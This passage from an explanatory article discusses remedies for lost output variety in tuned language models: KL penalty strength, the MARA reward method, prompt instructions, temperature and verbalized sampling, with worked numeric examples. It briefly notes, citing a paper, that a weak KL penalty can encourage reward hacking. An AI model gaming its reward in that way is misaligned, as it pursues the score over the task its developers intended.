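**Strengthening the KL penalty** by doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect on the style in the opening example as halving its reward advantage, so the style's final share falls from 83% to 53%. But β divides every reward, so doubling it also halves the pressure toward correct answers. In a mathematics experiment in *PrAg-PO* (2026), a strong penalty of β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the templates around the training prompts.

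Weakening the penalty has costs too. *SAGE* (2026) notes that it can widen the range of correct solutions a model finds, but often makes training unstable, encourages reward hacking or lowers accuracy on the first attempt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains why a weak penalty can also reduce variety. A real network can't reproduce the optimal distribution exactly, so training has to settle for one that it can reach. Suppose the choice is between a varied model that is right 97% of the time and a narrow one that is right 99% of the time. The objective prefers the narrow model unless its KL divergence exceeds the varied model's by more than

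0.02 / β

This is 0.2 at β = 0.1 but 20 at β = 0.001, so with the weaker penalty the narrow model can differ much more from the reference model and still win.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a more selective penalty. It compares the trained model with the reference model only on correct answers, so the trained model isn't penalised for giving fewer wrong ones. If the reference model's correct answers are 80% prose and 20% lists, the penalty discourages any drift from that split. This would preserve a mixture of styles that developers already like, but it wouldn't make an overly rare style more common.

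**Raising the reward for unlikely answers.** GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to make all good answers equally likely, whereas the usual optimum keeps the original ratio of answers with equal rewards. In each batch of sampled answers, the method finds those whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one that the reference model considers most likely, z, as an anchor. It then replaces the reward of every answer y above the threshold with

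r(z) + β × ln(ref(z) / ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

Suppose that the reference model gives a correct prose answer a probability of 60%, a correct list 15% and a wrong answer 25%. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Ordinary training to the optimum nearly eliminates the wrong answer and keeps the 4:1 ratio, so prose ends at 80% and the list at 20%. Under MARA, the prose answer is the anchor and still earns 1. The list earns

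1 + 0.1 × ln(0.60 / 0.15) ≈ 1.14

The extra 0.14 multiplies the odds of the list over prose by exp(0.14 / 0.1), or about 4. This cancels the 4:1 ratio in favour of prose, so each answer ends at about 50%.

In the test where Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. The results for creative requests were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to an algorithm called RLOO. RLOO alone produced an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer per request. Adding MARA raised the average to 4.14, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The average reached 4.62 when they also reversed the direction of the KL penalty. Scores from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45 and 1.60 respectively, so the extra variety did not reduce measured quality. The average distance in meaning between answers did not improve.

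MARA evens out the probabilities of individual answers, so a style with more good answers gets a larger total share. In an earlier example, a stock style had 10 possible openings and a freer style had 100. If all 110 were good enough, MARA's optimum would give the freer style 91% of the total probability. The method also depends heavily on the threshold for what counts as good enough. Among answers that pass it, less likely ones get larger bonuses, so if the reward model scores strange, badly written answers above the threshold, MARA would promote them.

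MARA can only add a bonus to answers that the model has sampled, so it cannot reinforce a style that never appears in those samples. The same limit applies to the method of Lochab and colleagues, which shifts training updates from common correct answers to rarer ones to even out their probabilities.

### Changing the prompt and the sampling

**Instructions.** The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to avoid, as OpenAI did with its rule against mentioning goblins in Codex. An instruction works only in prompts that include it.

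Instructions work better against some habits than others. Freeburg's instructions removed nearly all markdown but not GPT-4.1's em dashes, and banning a model's favourite character names produced new favourites. An instruction works best when it names a feature that the model can easily leave out and the writer doesn't mind losing altogether. "Never use a list" is easy to follow, but it also rules out numbered steps in a recipe.

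Raising the temperature makes less likely styles more common without the prompt having to name them, but it also causes more mistakes. When Springer and colleagues raised it for a model trained with ordinary SFT, the judged quality of its stories fell, and beyond a certain point their variety stopped increasing.

**Verbalized sampling.** A user can ask a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* introduced this method and tested it on commercial and open models. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with direct requests, and human ratings were 25.7% higher. The method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity and did not reduce factual accuracy or safety in the paper's tests.

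The method is based on the idea that typicality bias can leave a model giving only the most likely answer to each prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that answer is the same joke each time. In the paper's illustration, five separate requests all return the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. When the prompt asks for five jokes, the most likely answer is a list of different jokes, because lists in the training text rarely repeat an item. The paper argues that asking for probabilities as well increases variety further, because the most likely answer then approximates the range of jokes that the model learned in pretraining.

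The argument about lists is convincing, but the benefit of asking for probabilities is less certain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities, with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. Within the first 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 89.8% with the plain request and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.6% with the plain request and 89.8% with verbalized sampling. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking for several answers at once.

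The method also uses more text per request, and quality falls if the user asks for too many answers at once. The answers can still share a style. For example, three of the five coffee jokes in the illustration are a question followed by a punchline.

**Can prompting restore lost variety?** Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the loss of variety "at inference time alone", which seems to contradict the results for verbalized sampling. They base this on a test in which they switched off the written reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models and variety did not return. The clearest exception was stories, where the average distance in meaning rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 lost since the base model. Switching off the reasoning also reduced accuracy by 8% to 32% on most of the tests with checkable answers.

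The measurements don't conflict, because the two studies changed different things. Karouzos and colleagues still asked for one answer at a time, so the model kept returning its most likely one. Verbalized sampling prompts the model for a set of answers, which makes less likely answers part of a good response. A model can give an answer a very low probability after one prompt and a high probability after another, without any change to its weights.

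Karouzos and colleagues' broad conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they tested only one change to the prompt. Yun and colleagues also increased variety without retraining, by removing the chat template. But prompting may not restore all the lost variety. When Springer and colleagues asked tuned Qwen and Llama models for several stories in one conversation, the stories became more varied, but not as varied as the base models'. A direct test would be to use verbalized sampling with every released version of Olmo 3 and apply Karouzos and colleagues' measures.

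### Which style, and for whom?

Every remedy requires developers to choose a target. Those who rebalance data have to choose the new proportions, and those who use MARA have to decide which answers are good enough to become equally common. Human judgements don't provide a single target, because people disagree about style and want different styles for different tasks.

Suppose 60% of the people who ask a certain kind of question want a list and 40% want prose. If the two styles start out equally common, training to the optimum on their pooled votes at β = 0.1 puts lists in 98% of answers. The 40% who want prose almost never get it, even if the reward model is accurate.

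Restoring variety doesn't necessarily help them. A model that wrote lists in a random 60% of its answers would give people the style they want

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time, compared with 60% for a model that always wrote lists. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about the person or the request. It could learn which requests call for a list, or it could follow a preference that the user has set.

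Variety is more useful when one person sees many answers, or when many people's answers are seen together. A parent who asks for a bedtime story may be delighted with one about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, but a teacher whose thirty pupils have each asked for a story will notice that Elias is in most of them. Ratings of individual answers don't reveal this repetition, so a developer who relies on them is in effect treating variety as unimportant.

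Giving different users different styles also has risks. The goblins began as a side effect of an optional personality, and an instruction that suits one product can annoy the users of another. Developers still have to choose a default for people who never change a setting, but they can make it easy to override, as OpenAI did by giving Codex users a command to bring the goblins back.
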